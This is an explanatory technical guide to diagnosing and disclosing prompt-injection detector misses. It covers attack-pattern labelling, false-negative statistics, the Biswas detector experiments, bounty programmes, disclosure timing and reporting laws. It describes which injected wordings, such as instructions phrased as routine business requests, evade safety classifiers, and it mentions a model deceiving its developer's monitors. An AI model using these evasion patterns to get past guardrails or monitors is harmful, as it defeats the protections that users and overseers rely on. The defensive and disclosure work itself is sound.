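A self-reported confidence is part of the text a language model generates, and it can differ from the probability the model assigned to its verdict. When an operator asks for a verdict and a confidence, the model might write "0.95" after a verdict to which it gave a probability of 0.60. Biswas avoided this problem by scoring his judge only from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

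Injected text can lower a self-reported confidence score. Yao and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which such text made a guardrail's judge report a confidence below the level needed to flag the input. In their own experiments, planted notes changed computed probabilities too, but a computed probability at least measures how strongly the model favoured its verdict. A bypass report should therefore state whether its confidence score is self-reported or computed, and an analyst who sorts misses by confidence should keep the two kinds separate.

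## Grouping misses by attack pattern and tracing the cause

A confidence score shows how close a detector came to catching an attack, but not why it missed. To look for the reason, the email company groups its attacks by shared features and compares how often the detector misses each group. If one group has a much higher FNR than the rest, its misses are systematic. The company then has to work out which feature of the group causes the misses, because attacks that share one feature often share several.

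### Labels that two people can agree on

The invoice email's record gives its attack pattern as "indirect prompt injection". That label is useless for grouping here, because it fits every attack in the company's test. The company needs finer labels, and it should record five things separately:

| Label | Question it answers | Invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | How does the text try to get its way? | An instruction worded as a routine request |
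| Harm topic | What does the attacker want? | Disclosure of private mail |
| Language | Which language or languages does it use? | English |
| Delivery route | How did it reach the classifier? | Body of an incoming email |
| Conversation length | How many messages does the attack need? | One |

A combined label such as "French payment scam" would hide whether the detector has trouble with French or with payments. If each of the five labels had three possible values, reviewers would also need 243 definitions to cover every combination, compared with 15 for the separate values.

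Reviewers should be able to give an attack more than one value for the same label. An email may be partly in German and partly in English, and two equally careful reviewers who have to pick one language will sometimes pick differently.

Reviewers should label the attacks without knowing which ones the detector caught. Otherwise, they may see subtlety in the misses that they would overlook in the attacks it caught. "Evasive" is a bad label because it describes the outcome. A group with that label would have a high false negative rate whatever the detector's weaknesses were.

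In the company's 200 test attacks, the reviewers find three techniques, and each attack happens to use only one:

- **Pattern A:** the email openly orders the assistant to drop its instructions.
- **Pattern B:** the email encodes or disguises the instruction.
- **Pattern C:** the instruction reads like a routine business request.

To measure agreement, two reviewers label the same attacks independently. Suppose that both put 34 attacks in pattern C, both leave out 152, and they disagree about 14. They agree on 93% of the attacks, but some of that is luck, because most attacks are not in pattern C and two careless reviewers would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

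κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first reviewer put 40 attacks (20%) in pattern C and the second put 42 (21%). They would agree by chance on 0.20 × 0.21 + 0.80 × 0.79 = 67.4% of the attacks, so κ = (0.93 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.79. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. If both reviewers give a label to the same 2 attacks, and each also gives it to 5 attacks that the other doesn't, they agree on 95% of the 200 attacks, but kappa is only 0.26. The company should calculate kappa for each label and rewrite the definitions of labels with low kappa.

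It should also check whether the reviewers' disagreements change the result. The detector missed 21 of the 40 attacks that the first reviewer assigned to pattern C. If it missed 19 of the second reviewer's 42, the FNR is 45% instead of 52.5%, and pattern C is a serious weakness by either reviewer's count.

### How finely the public vocabularies describe a miss

Organisations need a common vocabulary to compare reports, but most public ones are too coarse for diagnosing a classifier. In the July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the entry for evading an AI model, AML.T0015, has no subdivisions. Nearly any miss that an attacker caused on purpose would fit it, so it is as uninformative as the label "evasive".

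ATLAS divides prompt injection (AML.T0051) by how the attack arrives. A direct injection comes from the user, an indirect one comes through another data source, and a triggered one takes effect after a user action or a system event. All obfuscation has a single entry, AML.T0068, which covers invisible formatting, instructions inside images and encoded text. These may need different repairs, since the software that prepares the input could extract invisible text, for instance, while the classifier may need new training examples to recognise encoded instructions.

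The jailbreak entry, AML.T0054, comes closest to describing techniques. It lists nine common strategies, including role-play, fiction and gradual escalation over several messages, but none has its own ID. One of the nine combines encoding, translation and euphemism, so a reviewer who used it would group foreign-language misses with encoded ones. It also overlaps with AML.T0068, so two reviewers could reasonably give the same attack different IDs.

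ATLAS entries also change. MITRE added triggered injection in November 2025, so an older report can't have that label even if it fits. A report that uses an ATLAS ID should therefore include the release number.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), whereas ATLAS has separate entries for the two. So two companies that each report how many prompt injections they missed may be counting different things.

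AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, covers accidental failures as well as attacks. Its *Taxonomy Library* sorts problems by their effect (on security, ethics or performance) and by six stages of development, from business understanding to deployment. The bounty programme 0DIN applies one of the security codes, S0400 ("model bypass"), when someone manipulates a coding assistant into attacking other systems, so the code covers more than classifier misses.

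AVID's structure is more useful than its categories, because a record can have several tags and organisations can add their own labels. For example, AVID tags the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay with ingest poisoning, group fairness, toxicity and the deployment stage. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the database now treats its own taxonomy as one option among several, because no single scheme covers everything that can go wrong with AI.

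For the email company's three patterns, the vocabularies compare as follows:

| Vocabulary | Closest entries | Can it separate A, B and C? |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection; prompt obfuscation | Only B from the other two |
| OWASP | Indirect prompt injection | No |
| AVID | Model bypass | No |

The company therefore needs its own technique labels for diagnosis. It can add the nearest public ID to each report that it shares.

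### The false-negative rate of each pattern

With the labels in place, the company counts the attacks and misses in each pattern:

| Pattern | Attacks | Misses | FNR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open command | 100 | 4 | 4% | 2% to 10% |
| B, disguised text | 60 | 5 | 8.3% | 4% to 18% |
| C, routine request | 40 | 21 | 52.5% | 37% to 67% |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

The overall FNR of 15% doesn't describe any of the three patterns well, because the detector misses more than half of the pattern C attacks but only 9 of the other 160 (5.6%).

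Suppose also that 19 of the 21 pattern-C misses are among the 24 misses that have an average score of 0.02. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would then catch two of the 21 pattern-C misses and four of the nine in patterns A and B. Pattern C is mostly a ranking failure, so the company should look there first for a problem that new training data could fix.

#### Why the misses alone are not enough

A company that only collected bypass reports would see 21 misses from pattern C, 5 from B and 4 from A. It might conclude that the detector is bad at pattern C, but the same 30 misses could come from a test with a different mix of attacks:

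| Pattern | Misses | Attacks in the company's test | FNR | Attacks in another possible test | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100 | 4% | 27 | 15% |
| B | 5 | 60 | 8% | 33 | 15% |
| C | 21 | 40 | 52.5% | 140 | 15% |

In the other test, the detector is equally weak on all three patterns, and pattern C produces the most misses only because it is the most common. The reviewers can tell the two cases apart only by counting the attacks the detector caught, so they have to label those as well, using the same definitions.

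AVID's *Base Classes* distinguishes an "issue", which rests on one or a few samples, from a "measurement", which is quantitative. A bypass report is an issue in this sense, and a pattern's false negative rate is a measurement.

The caught attacks may also explain why the audit put the FNR in live mail at about 40%, far above the 15% on the test. If the detector does equally well on each pattern in live mail, about 73% of live attacks would have to belong to pattern C to produce that figure. In that case, roughly 58% of the 1,200 attacks that the detector caught would also belong to pattern C. The company can check this by labelling a random sample of them. If only 20% turn out to be pattern C, a different mix of patterns can't explain most of the gap, and the live attacks are probably harder in some other way. (The 40% is itself very uncertain, so a smaller difference from 58% would mean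 little.)

#### Near-duplicates, small groups and luck

Attackers often reuse a template, so one miss can look like many. Suppose 16 of the 40 pattern-C attacks were copies of one email with different names, and the detector missed all 16. Counting the template once would leave 25 distinct attacks with 6 misses. The FNR would fall from 52.5% to 24%, with an interval of 11% to 43%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 52.5% is the share of test emails that got through, including copies. The 24% is a better guide to how widely the detector fails on pattern C, so it is the one to use for diagnosis. Biswas removed duplicates within and across his datasets before scoring anything.

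Small groups give unstable rates. A group with two misses in three attacks has an FNR of 67%, but its confidence interval runs from 21% to 94%. Such a group needs more examples before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

A company that compares many small groups will also find some that look bad by chance. Suppose the detector misses 15% of every kind of attack, and the company sorts its 200 attacks into 40 groups of five, by language, sender, topic and so on. Each group then has a 2.7% chance of containing three or more misses, an FNR of at least 60%. The chance that at least one of the 40 groups has an FNR that high is 66%.

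A simple safeguard is to divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of groups. With 40 groups, a result then counts only if luck would produce it less than 0.125% of the time. Four misses in a group of five would not meet this threshold. Pattern C meets it easily, since 21 or more misses in 40 would occur about once in 30 million tests if its true FNR were 15%. The company can also look for weak groups in half of its attacks and test them on the other half, which helps when nobody has kept count of the groups tried.

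A high FNR can also mean that the labels are wrong. Biswas first ran his detectors on every attack category in BIPIA, a public collection of documents with inserted instructions. The attacks scored about the same as the harmless documents, but many of them were ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, which a detector is arguably right to pass. He removed those categories and kept seven. The boundary is still debatable, because he lists translating a response as an ordinary task but kept the language translation category.

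### Automatic clustering and slice discovery

Reviewers can only compare patterns they thought to label, but clustering software may find others. A model converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and an algorithm groups attacks whose embeddings are close together. The company then calculates each cluster's FNR and reads some of the emails to see what they have in common. The clusters have to include caught attacks as well as missed ones, because the FNR is the share of all attacks in a cluster that the classifier missed.

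Slice discovery uses the classifier's errors to form the groups, called slices. The paper *Domino* (2022) requires that the classifier do worse on a slice and that the slice be coherent. Researchers have trouble checking either requirement because most public datasets don't list the slices on which a model fails. *Domino* therefore proposes testing discovery methods on many datasets with known weak slices and counting how often a method finds them.

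A slice can meet both requirements and still mislead. Suppose the software finds a cluster of 12 attacks with 9 misses, and a reviewer notices that they all mention invoices. The test contains 50 attacks that mention invoices, and the detector missed 10 of them, an FNR of 20%, which is not much above the overall 15%. The reviewer's description covers all 50 attacks, but the software had picked out the small part of that group that contained 9 of the 10 misses.

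*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites work by Johnson and colleagues, who found that models that do badly on a discovered slice often do no worse than usual on the full set of examples of the same concept. The paper's own tool, SemSlicer, instead starts with a criterion stated by the user and looks for every example that meets it. The company could use clustering to come up with ideas and a tool like SemSlicer to test them.

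In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), 15 participants looked at slices of images and guessed where a model failed. The slices seemed to help somewhat compared with a random sample of errors. But participants who saw the same slice formed different hypotheses, and a description that fitted most of a slice did not reliably identify images on which the model did worse. This is weak evidence about how well security staff would read clusters of emails, because the experiment was small and used images instead of text. The company can still have two people describe each cluster separately and test both descriptions.

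Software often produces more slices than anyone can check. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks them by how consistently the model errs within a slice and how similar the slice's members are, and it multiplies the result by a penalty for small slices:

ρ = 1 − e^(−N/τ)

Here N is the slice's effective size and τ sets how strong the penalty is. With τ = 10, a slice of 3 keeps 26% of its score and a slice of 40 keeps 98%. The first part of the ranking would help less with a safety classifier. If a slice contains only missed attacks, all the errors are the same, because "harmless" is the only wrong answer the classifier can give to an attack.

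Embeddings may group emails by subject rather than by attack technique. Biswas had a similar problem when he trained his own detector on embeddings. It flagged nearly every harmless document from an unfamiliar source, so it had learned to recognise the kind of document instead of the attack. He also trained a model to distinguish direct attacks from three other kinds. The direct attacks came from the same benchmark as the harmless prompts used to set his thresholds. The model separated all three other kinds from the direct attacks almost perfectly, including jailbreaks, which the detectors caught well. Difference from the direct attacks therefore couldn't by itself explain why the detectors missed some kinds and caught others.

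### Changing one feature at a time

The detector misses pattern C far more often than pattern A, but the routine wording may not be the cause. Pattern-C emails might also be longer, or have the instruction in a different place. To separate these explanations, the company runs the detector on a matched pair, which is two versions of the same email that differ in one feature.

Suppose that the company makes three altered versions of each of the 40 pattern-C attacks, with these (invented) results:

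| Change to the 40 emails | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded as an open command | 21 | 4 |
| Rest of the email cut to half its length | 21 | 20 |
| Instruction moved to the start | 21 | 19 |

Only the wording makes a large difference, as shown by the pairs in which the verdict changed. Suppose the detector missed the original and caught the reworded version in 18 pairs, and did the opposite in one. If wording had no effect, each of these 19 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 13,000 tests.

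Rewording an instruction to create a matched pair can change its length or meaning, so someone should confirm that each altered version still asks for the same thing and still counts as an attack. The company should also exclude the altered emails from its FNR, because nobody sent them.

Changing one feature at a time can fail to show that a miss depends on two features together. The detector might catch an attack with routine wording in a short email and one with open commands in a long email, but miss one with routine wording in a long email. To find this, the company has to test all four combinations of wording and length.

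#### Functional tests and HateCheck

Matched pairs can also include harmless texts. If the detector flags both an attack and a security newsletter that quotes the attack as a warning, the detector is probably reacting to the words rather than the email's purpose.

Research on hate-speech classifiers made this kind of comparison systematic. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) argued that accuracy on held-out data doesn't reveal a model's specific weak points, and may overstate how well the model will work elsewhere because the datasets have gaps and biases. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed people from civil society groups to decide what a classifier should handle, then created 29 functional tests, each a set of short cases about one ability. Annotators checked the cases. The tests revealed critical weaknesses in models that were close to the state of the art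 at the time and in two popular commercial models.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. Some tests cover hateful posts, such as those with slurs or profanity. Others cover posts that share words with the hateful ones but are clearly not hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. A classifier that flags every post with a certain word will do well on the hateful cases and badly on the non-hateful ones.

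A higher FNR on a translated attack doesn't prove that the language is the cause, because translating an attack often changes more than its language. The extension, for example, leaves out the English tests for reclaimed slurs and for slurs with a second, harmless meaning, because most of the other languages have no direct equivalent. The tests for unusual spellings also needed changes for Arabic and Mandarin, which don't use the Latin alphabet.

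Detectors of injected instructions also fail this kind of contrast test. ProtectAI-v2 wrongly flagged 46% of Biswas's harmless prompts with words typical of attacks, and the larger and smaller versions of Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 19% and 13%. Biswas had set the detectors' thresholds for an FPR of 1%.

A functional test can show that a weakness exists, but its results, like a red team's success rate, do not measure the FNR on live traffic. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a classifier might handle 20 short, clear cases of a technique and still miss it in a long email.

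### Wording and embedding in three detectors

Biswas used a two-by-two experiment to find out why his three detectors missed hidden instructions. He varied the instruction, which either asked for harmful content or used harmless-sounding words to change how the model answers. He also varied the setting, presenting the instruction either alone or embedded in a document. These are the average attack scores:

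| Detector | Harmless-sounding, alone | Harmless-sounding, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

He concludes that the detectors react to the content of an instruction and do not recognise that someone has inserted it into a document. The second part holds for all three detectors, since a detector that recognised insertion should give embedded instructions higher scores, and none did so by more than 0.004.

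The rest of the explanation fits only the larger Prompt-Guard-2. It scored harmful instructions much higher than harmless-sounding ones, whether they stood alone or were embedded, and embedding made less difference. ProtectAI-v2 scored harmless-sounding instructions more than twice as high as harmful ones when they stood alone, and embedding sharply lowered both scores. The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 scored the two kinds almost equally when they stood alone, and embedding lowered its scores too. Its weakness therefore looks more like ProtectAI-v2's than the larger Prompt-Guard-2's.

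#### The length control

An embedded instruction is part of a longer text, so length alone might have lowered ProtectAI-v2's scores. To test this, Biswas surrounded the same harmless-sounding instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007 with the document and 0.600 with the padding, so length can't explain the difference. Truncation can't explain the misses in his main test either, because the longest document had 206 tokens and the detectors accept 512.

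This is good evidence that the surrounding text affects ProtectAI-v2, but it doesn't show which property of the text matters. Padding differs from a real document in vocabulary, punctuation and coherence, and a detector may flag meaningless text even when it contains no instruction. Scoring the padding alone would help test this.

The control is less informative about Prompt-Guard-2. Its scores for these instructions stayed near zero throughout, so a document could hardly lower them further.

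#### What the experiment leaves open

Only the comparison between settings is a matched pair, because the instruction stays the same. The harmful and harmless-sounding instructions ask for different things, so they differ in purpose and vocabulary as well as in how harmful they sound. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter would have to phrase the same request both ways, as the email company did with its 40 attacks.

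Moving an instruction into a document can also change whether a detector should flag it. A request to reply in another language is ordinary when it comes from the user, but it is an attack when an outsider plants it in a document. ProtectAI-v2's score of 0.523 for harmless-sounding instructions on their own may therefore reflect false alarms. If so, the detector had never recognised these instructions as attacks, and embedding them in documents removed the false alarms.

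The average scores don't show how many attacks got through, because a few high scores can raise an average above the threshold even when most attacks score below it. For embedded, harmless-sounding instructions, ProtectAI-v2 averages 0.070 against a threshold of 0.028, and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 averages 0.005 against a threshold of 0.004. Biswas also gives no confidence intervals for these averages, so small differences between them may be noise.

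The choice of documents may also matter. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents in the main test, so some documents evidently raise its score. The two-by-two experiment used a fixed set of documents, and others might lower the scores less. In the main test, the instruction always came at the end. Biswas thinks its position is unlikely to matter much, but he didn't vary it.

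## Sending, sharing and publishing reports

The email company can start on a repair once it knows that its detector misses requests worded like routine business. An outsider who finds the same weakness must first get the developer's attention, and the developers of other detectors may need the report just as much. Suppose a security researcher, testing on her own accounts, writes a pattern-C email that gets past the detectors of three AI companies. Each company has its own rules on whether it accepts and pays for her report and when she may talk about it.

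### Which channels accept a missed attack

She can choose among three kinds of channel. A vulnerability disclosure programme takes reports of security flaws and usually promises not to sue finders who follow its rules. A bug bounty also pays finders. A content-report form, often a button inside the product, collects complaints about what a model wrote. A missed attack fits none of these well, because the software ran as designed but the classifier misjudged a text.

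The main laboratories keep most such reports out of their public bounties. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March that excludes jailbreaks. It accepts prompt injection if an attacker's text can, at least 50% of the time, take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Anthropic's public bounty covers the company's infrastructure and code, and finders have to email jailbreaks to a separate address. Google's programme for AI flaws excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections and directs people to the reporting buttons in its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

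Two of the companies pay for some jailbreaks through programmes that people must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers money for universal jailbreaks, which get past Anthropic's classifiers on a wide range of questions. Participants must use them to extract answers to a confidential list of harmful biological questions. OpenAI (2026) made a similar biology programme permanent in July and doubled its reward. The largest payments are for ordinary security flaws, for which OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 including bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

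| Programme | What it accepts | Jailbreaks | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in its products | Not its subject | $172,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Agent hijacking and other abuse risks | Excluded | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks on a set challenge | Accepted | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excluded; separate email address | Not in the policy |
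| Anthropic, model safety (private) | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Accepted | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak data, among others | Excluded; in-product form | $20,000 |

The invoice email from the audit would earn nothing in any of these programmes because the assistant ignored it, even though it got past the detector. An email that does work can still fall short of OpenAI's 50% rule. If a classifier passes an email 70% of the time, and the agent follows the email's instructions in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds 42% of the time. The report is then out of scope, even though the classifier's failure is serious.

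Google argues that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems, because it exists to collect reports of security flaws and abuse. Cost is probably another reason for such exclusions. The email company's detector misses about half of all pattern-C attacks, so anyone who knew the pattern could keep writing new misses and claim a reward for each. Anthropic's public bounty handles this problem in software by paying once for all flaws that share a cause. Pattern C could also count as one flaw, but no programme in the table clearly pays for it. It is too narrow for the universal-jailbreak programmes, and it qualifies elsewhere only if the attack also does something harmful. The paid reports are therefore an even more biased sample of misses than the full set of reports.

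Some of the rules are unclear. Longpre and colleagues write that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them, which seems to contradict SecurityWeek's account. Both may be right, since Google pays for reports of leaked data and altered accounts, and a prompt injection can cause either. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 and a December 2025 copy of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* give different email addresses for jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues found that such duplicate addresses confuse even experienced researchers, and they think this is one reason many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

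### From one developer to the others

The researcher's email got past three detectors, so three companies need to know about it. Anthropic's older disclosure programme (2026), which closed in May, told finders to send a separate report to every affected organisation. She would have to fill in three forms with different questions, and the companies might not discuss the reports with each other.

She could instead go to a coordinator, which contacts the affected companies, passes on the technical details and helps them agree on a publication date. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long experience with software flaws that affect many vendors. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers are less likely than software security experts to know about coordinators.

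Their survey of 12 reporting systems also compared what happens to a report after someone submits it:

| Process | Systems out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Allows anonymous reports | 3 |
| Has a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Coordinates with other organisations | 8 |
| Gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 |

The figure of eight is based on organisations' stated processes, not on how often they share anything. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The anonymity figure may also be out of date. It counts the forms of CERT, the AI Incident Database and Anthropic, and Anthropic's has since been replaced. The replacement requires testers to create their accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty.

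FLARE-AI, a reporting form built by Longpre and colleagues, is meant to replace the three submissions with one. The researcher would fill it in once, and the software would turn her answers into a file that other programs can read. She could download the file without sending it to anyone, because FLARE-AI stores nothing on its servers by default. If she wanted to send it, the software would suggest recipients based on her answers. It would list the developer of any model she named, CERT if she reported a security flaw, and the incident databases if harm had already happened. She would choose from the list, and the software would deliver the report through the recipients' own systems or by email, converting it to their formats where necessary.

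In the published design, developers receive the full technical report, while incident databases receive only the public part. For a missed attack, the developer would get the email itself, and the database would get the pattern, the product and the date.

The design draws on consultations in mid-2025 with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including laboratories, coordinators, bounty platforms and universities. Some of the security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. They warned that slight variations of one prompt could flood the system with near-identical reports, and suggested using software to recognise reports with similar meanings. For reports of misses, the software would need to link the variations without deleting them, because a detector may catch one and miss another.

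These consultations show that people could use the form and that several organisations wanted the reports, but not that more people will report flaws or that developers will fix them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. Researchers could test both fairly by giving some finders FLARE-AI and others the existing forms, then comparing how many reports reach each affected developer and how long each fix takes. Counting submissions would not be enough, because one report sent to three companies would count three times.

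### How much to publish, and when

A published example lets other people rerun the attack, check its label and test their own classifiers. It also gives attackers a text that works until the developer fixes the classifier. In ordinary software security, people who find a flaw usually give the vendor a deadline to fix it before they publish. CERT normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts a vendor, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure led software companies to release patches much faster.

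The evidence from software applies only partly to classifiers. A software patch usually closes a specific hole, and the finder can check that it has, but a developer can make a classifier flag one reported email without changing how it handles the next one with the same wording. If the email company's new version flags the invoice email but still misses half of the other pattern-C attacks, publishing the invoice email would still show attackers a weakness they could exploit. The company should base the publication date on the FNR for the pattern, measured on attacks it didn't use for the repair.

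How long to wait before publishing also depends on the type of product. When a developer updates a hosted classifier, every customer gets the new version at once, so a short delay may be enough. People who downloaded an open guard model can keep running the old version for years.

Finders, developers and researchers have three main alternatives to publishing everything immediately:

| Approach | What other defenders can do | What attackers learn |
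|---|---|---|
| Full release after a delay | Replay the attack, but only after the delay | The full text, ideally after the fix |
| Restricted access | Replay it at once if they are members | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Pattern and rates only | Write their own tests of the pattern | Which kind of attack to try |

With **delayed release**, someone has to set the date. Anthropic supports finders' right to publish in its public bounty policy, but tells them to wait for its written confirmation before they reveal even that a flaw exists. The policy has no deadline of its own, though it refers finders to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. A developer with no deadline has less reason to hurry. But a fixed deadline can expire while the classifier still misses the whole pattern, and the finder must then either publish a working attack or give up the threat of publication that makes the deadline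 useful.

**Restricted access** lets selected defenders work on the full example immediately. Private bounties are much more restrictive. Participants in Anthropic's model safety programme sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal any jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's biology programme also requires such an agreement. These rules protect dangerous material, but they prevent outsiders from checking how many bypasses participants found or whether the repairs worked. Sharing an example with more organisations makes a leak more likely. If 30 organisations hold it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 26%.

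Anthropic's public policy lets finders report similar flaws in other companies' products to those companies. The researcher could therefore tell the other two companies that her email gets past their detectors, but she would need Anthropic's agreement before telling them that it also gets past Anthropic's.

**Publishing only the pattern and rates** protects less when an attacker can easily recreate the example. In the email company's test, the detector missed 52.5% of pattern C emails and 8.3% of pattern B emails. An attacker whose emails resemble those in the test would therefore need roughly two attempts on average to get one through with pattern C (1/0.525), and 12 with pattern B (1/0.083). Once the company has described pattern C, withholding the invoice email gives little protection. Withholding an example protects much more when the bypass depends on an unusual text that few people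 would think of.

A rate without examples is also hard to check. Another team can't tell whether some of the 21 missed emails were harmless under the policy, or whether several were copies of one template. The company could let an independent reviewer examine the emails in confidence and publish the reviewer's count. It could also publish the pattern-C attacks it caught to show how it applied the label, but attackers could learn from them which wording to avoid.

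For pattern C, a reasonable sequence is to send the full email to the three companies at once, tell other defenders about the pattern, and publish the detailed rates and examples after the companies have measured an improvement. If attackers already use the pattern widely, secrecy is harder to justify, because defenders are the main people who lack the information. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a finder has published or soon will, but only the CERT and Google forms include a question about this.

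### Personal data and material that is illegal to hold

A real missed email may contain names, bank details and other people's messages. The email company can keep the original in restricted storage and share a copy with invented names and numbers. Before sharing the copy, it has to run the detector on it. If the score stays low, the copy reproduces the miss and is safe to share more widely. If the detector flags the copy, the original names or numbers affected the score, and the company may need to show the original to a few people under restricted access. The 40-token minimal case is often the simplest version to share, because it leaves out most of the email.

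FLARE-AI's design includes an automatic scan for personal data in text that reporters type. Such a scan can miss personal data, so it doesn't replace a human check.

Outside finders face stricter limits than the company. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, they must avoid other people's data, not keep any they obtain, and report any accidental access. A finder who saves somebody's mailbox as evidence that an attack worked breaks those rules. She can avoid this by testing on her own accounts with invented messages, as the researcher in the example did.

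Some material is illegal to possess whatever the reason. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, which can include synthetic images. A tester who saves such an image after a classifier misses it, or attaches it to a report, may commit an offence. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on this. Google sends such cases to a separate route for illegal content.

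FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves child sexual abuse material. If so, it blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety experts had recommended two separate reports. The first would contain the detailed evidence and go only to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, following that body's instructions. The second would name the affected model and state that someone had flagged a risk, but leave out the prompt and the output. The experts also wanted the warning to appear when a reporter chose a related category, such as harm to children, because people classify the same problem in different ways.

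A developer can't handle such a miss the same way as the invoice email. Nobody without legal authority to hold the input should copy it into an ordinary bug tracker, send it to a second reviewer or rerun it on a test system. The report can still record the time, the classifier's version and score, and a session identifier, so that authorised staff can find the case in the developer's logs.

Instructions for biological weapons may be dangerous to circulate even where holding them is legal. Both private biology programmes limit this risk by setting the challenge themselves and admitting only selected people. A finder outside those programmes should ask the developer for a secure channel before sending the content.

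### When the law requires a report

The main AI laws do not require most classifier misses to be reported. They place reporting duties on certain AI developers, not on outsiders who find misses, and most of those duties apply only in cases of serious harm.

| Law | Who has to report | Main trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions |
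| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incident, defined much as in SB 53 | 72 hours |

Under the **EU AI Act**, a serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

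- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A miss that leads to none of these is not a serious incident, however confident the classifier was. The third result is the broadest. For example, if a missed attack made a high-risk system leak private records, its provider would have to consider whether the leak broke such an obligation. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, but Article 55 already applies.

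**SB 53** covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It also includes injuries or deaths resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model disguised its actions so that a monitoring classifier passed them, that miss could be reportable even if the developer stopped the model in time. An outsider's jailbreak would not meet this condition, because the deception comes from the person rather than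 the model. Members of the public can also use California's reporting system, so a finder who suspects a critical safety incident doesn't have to rely on the developer to report it.

The **RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered a critical failure of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, so a universal jailbreak might have qualified even if it hurt no one. Later amendments brought the law much closer to SB 53, so a developer should not rely on summaries of the earlier text.

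None of the three laws would require the email company to report the invoice email. The company didn't develop a frontier model, an email assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the assistant sent nothing. If the assistant had forwarded private mail, European data-protection law would probably matter more than any AI law. It generally requires an organisation to notify the authorities of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Using FLARE-AI would not fulfil any of these duties, because it doesn't format reports for specific regulators.

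A government may act on a bypass even when nobody has reported harm. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood the concern to be about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software vulnerabilities. The company said these were already known and other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, and the government evidently judged it more serious.

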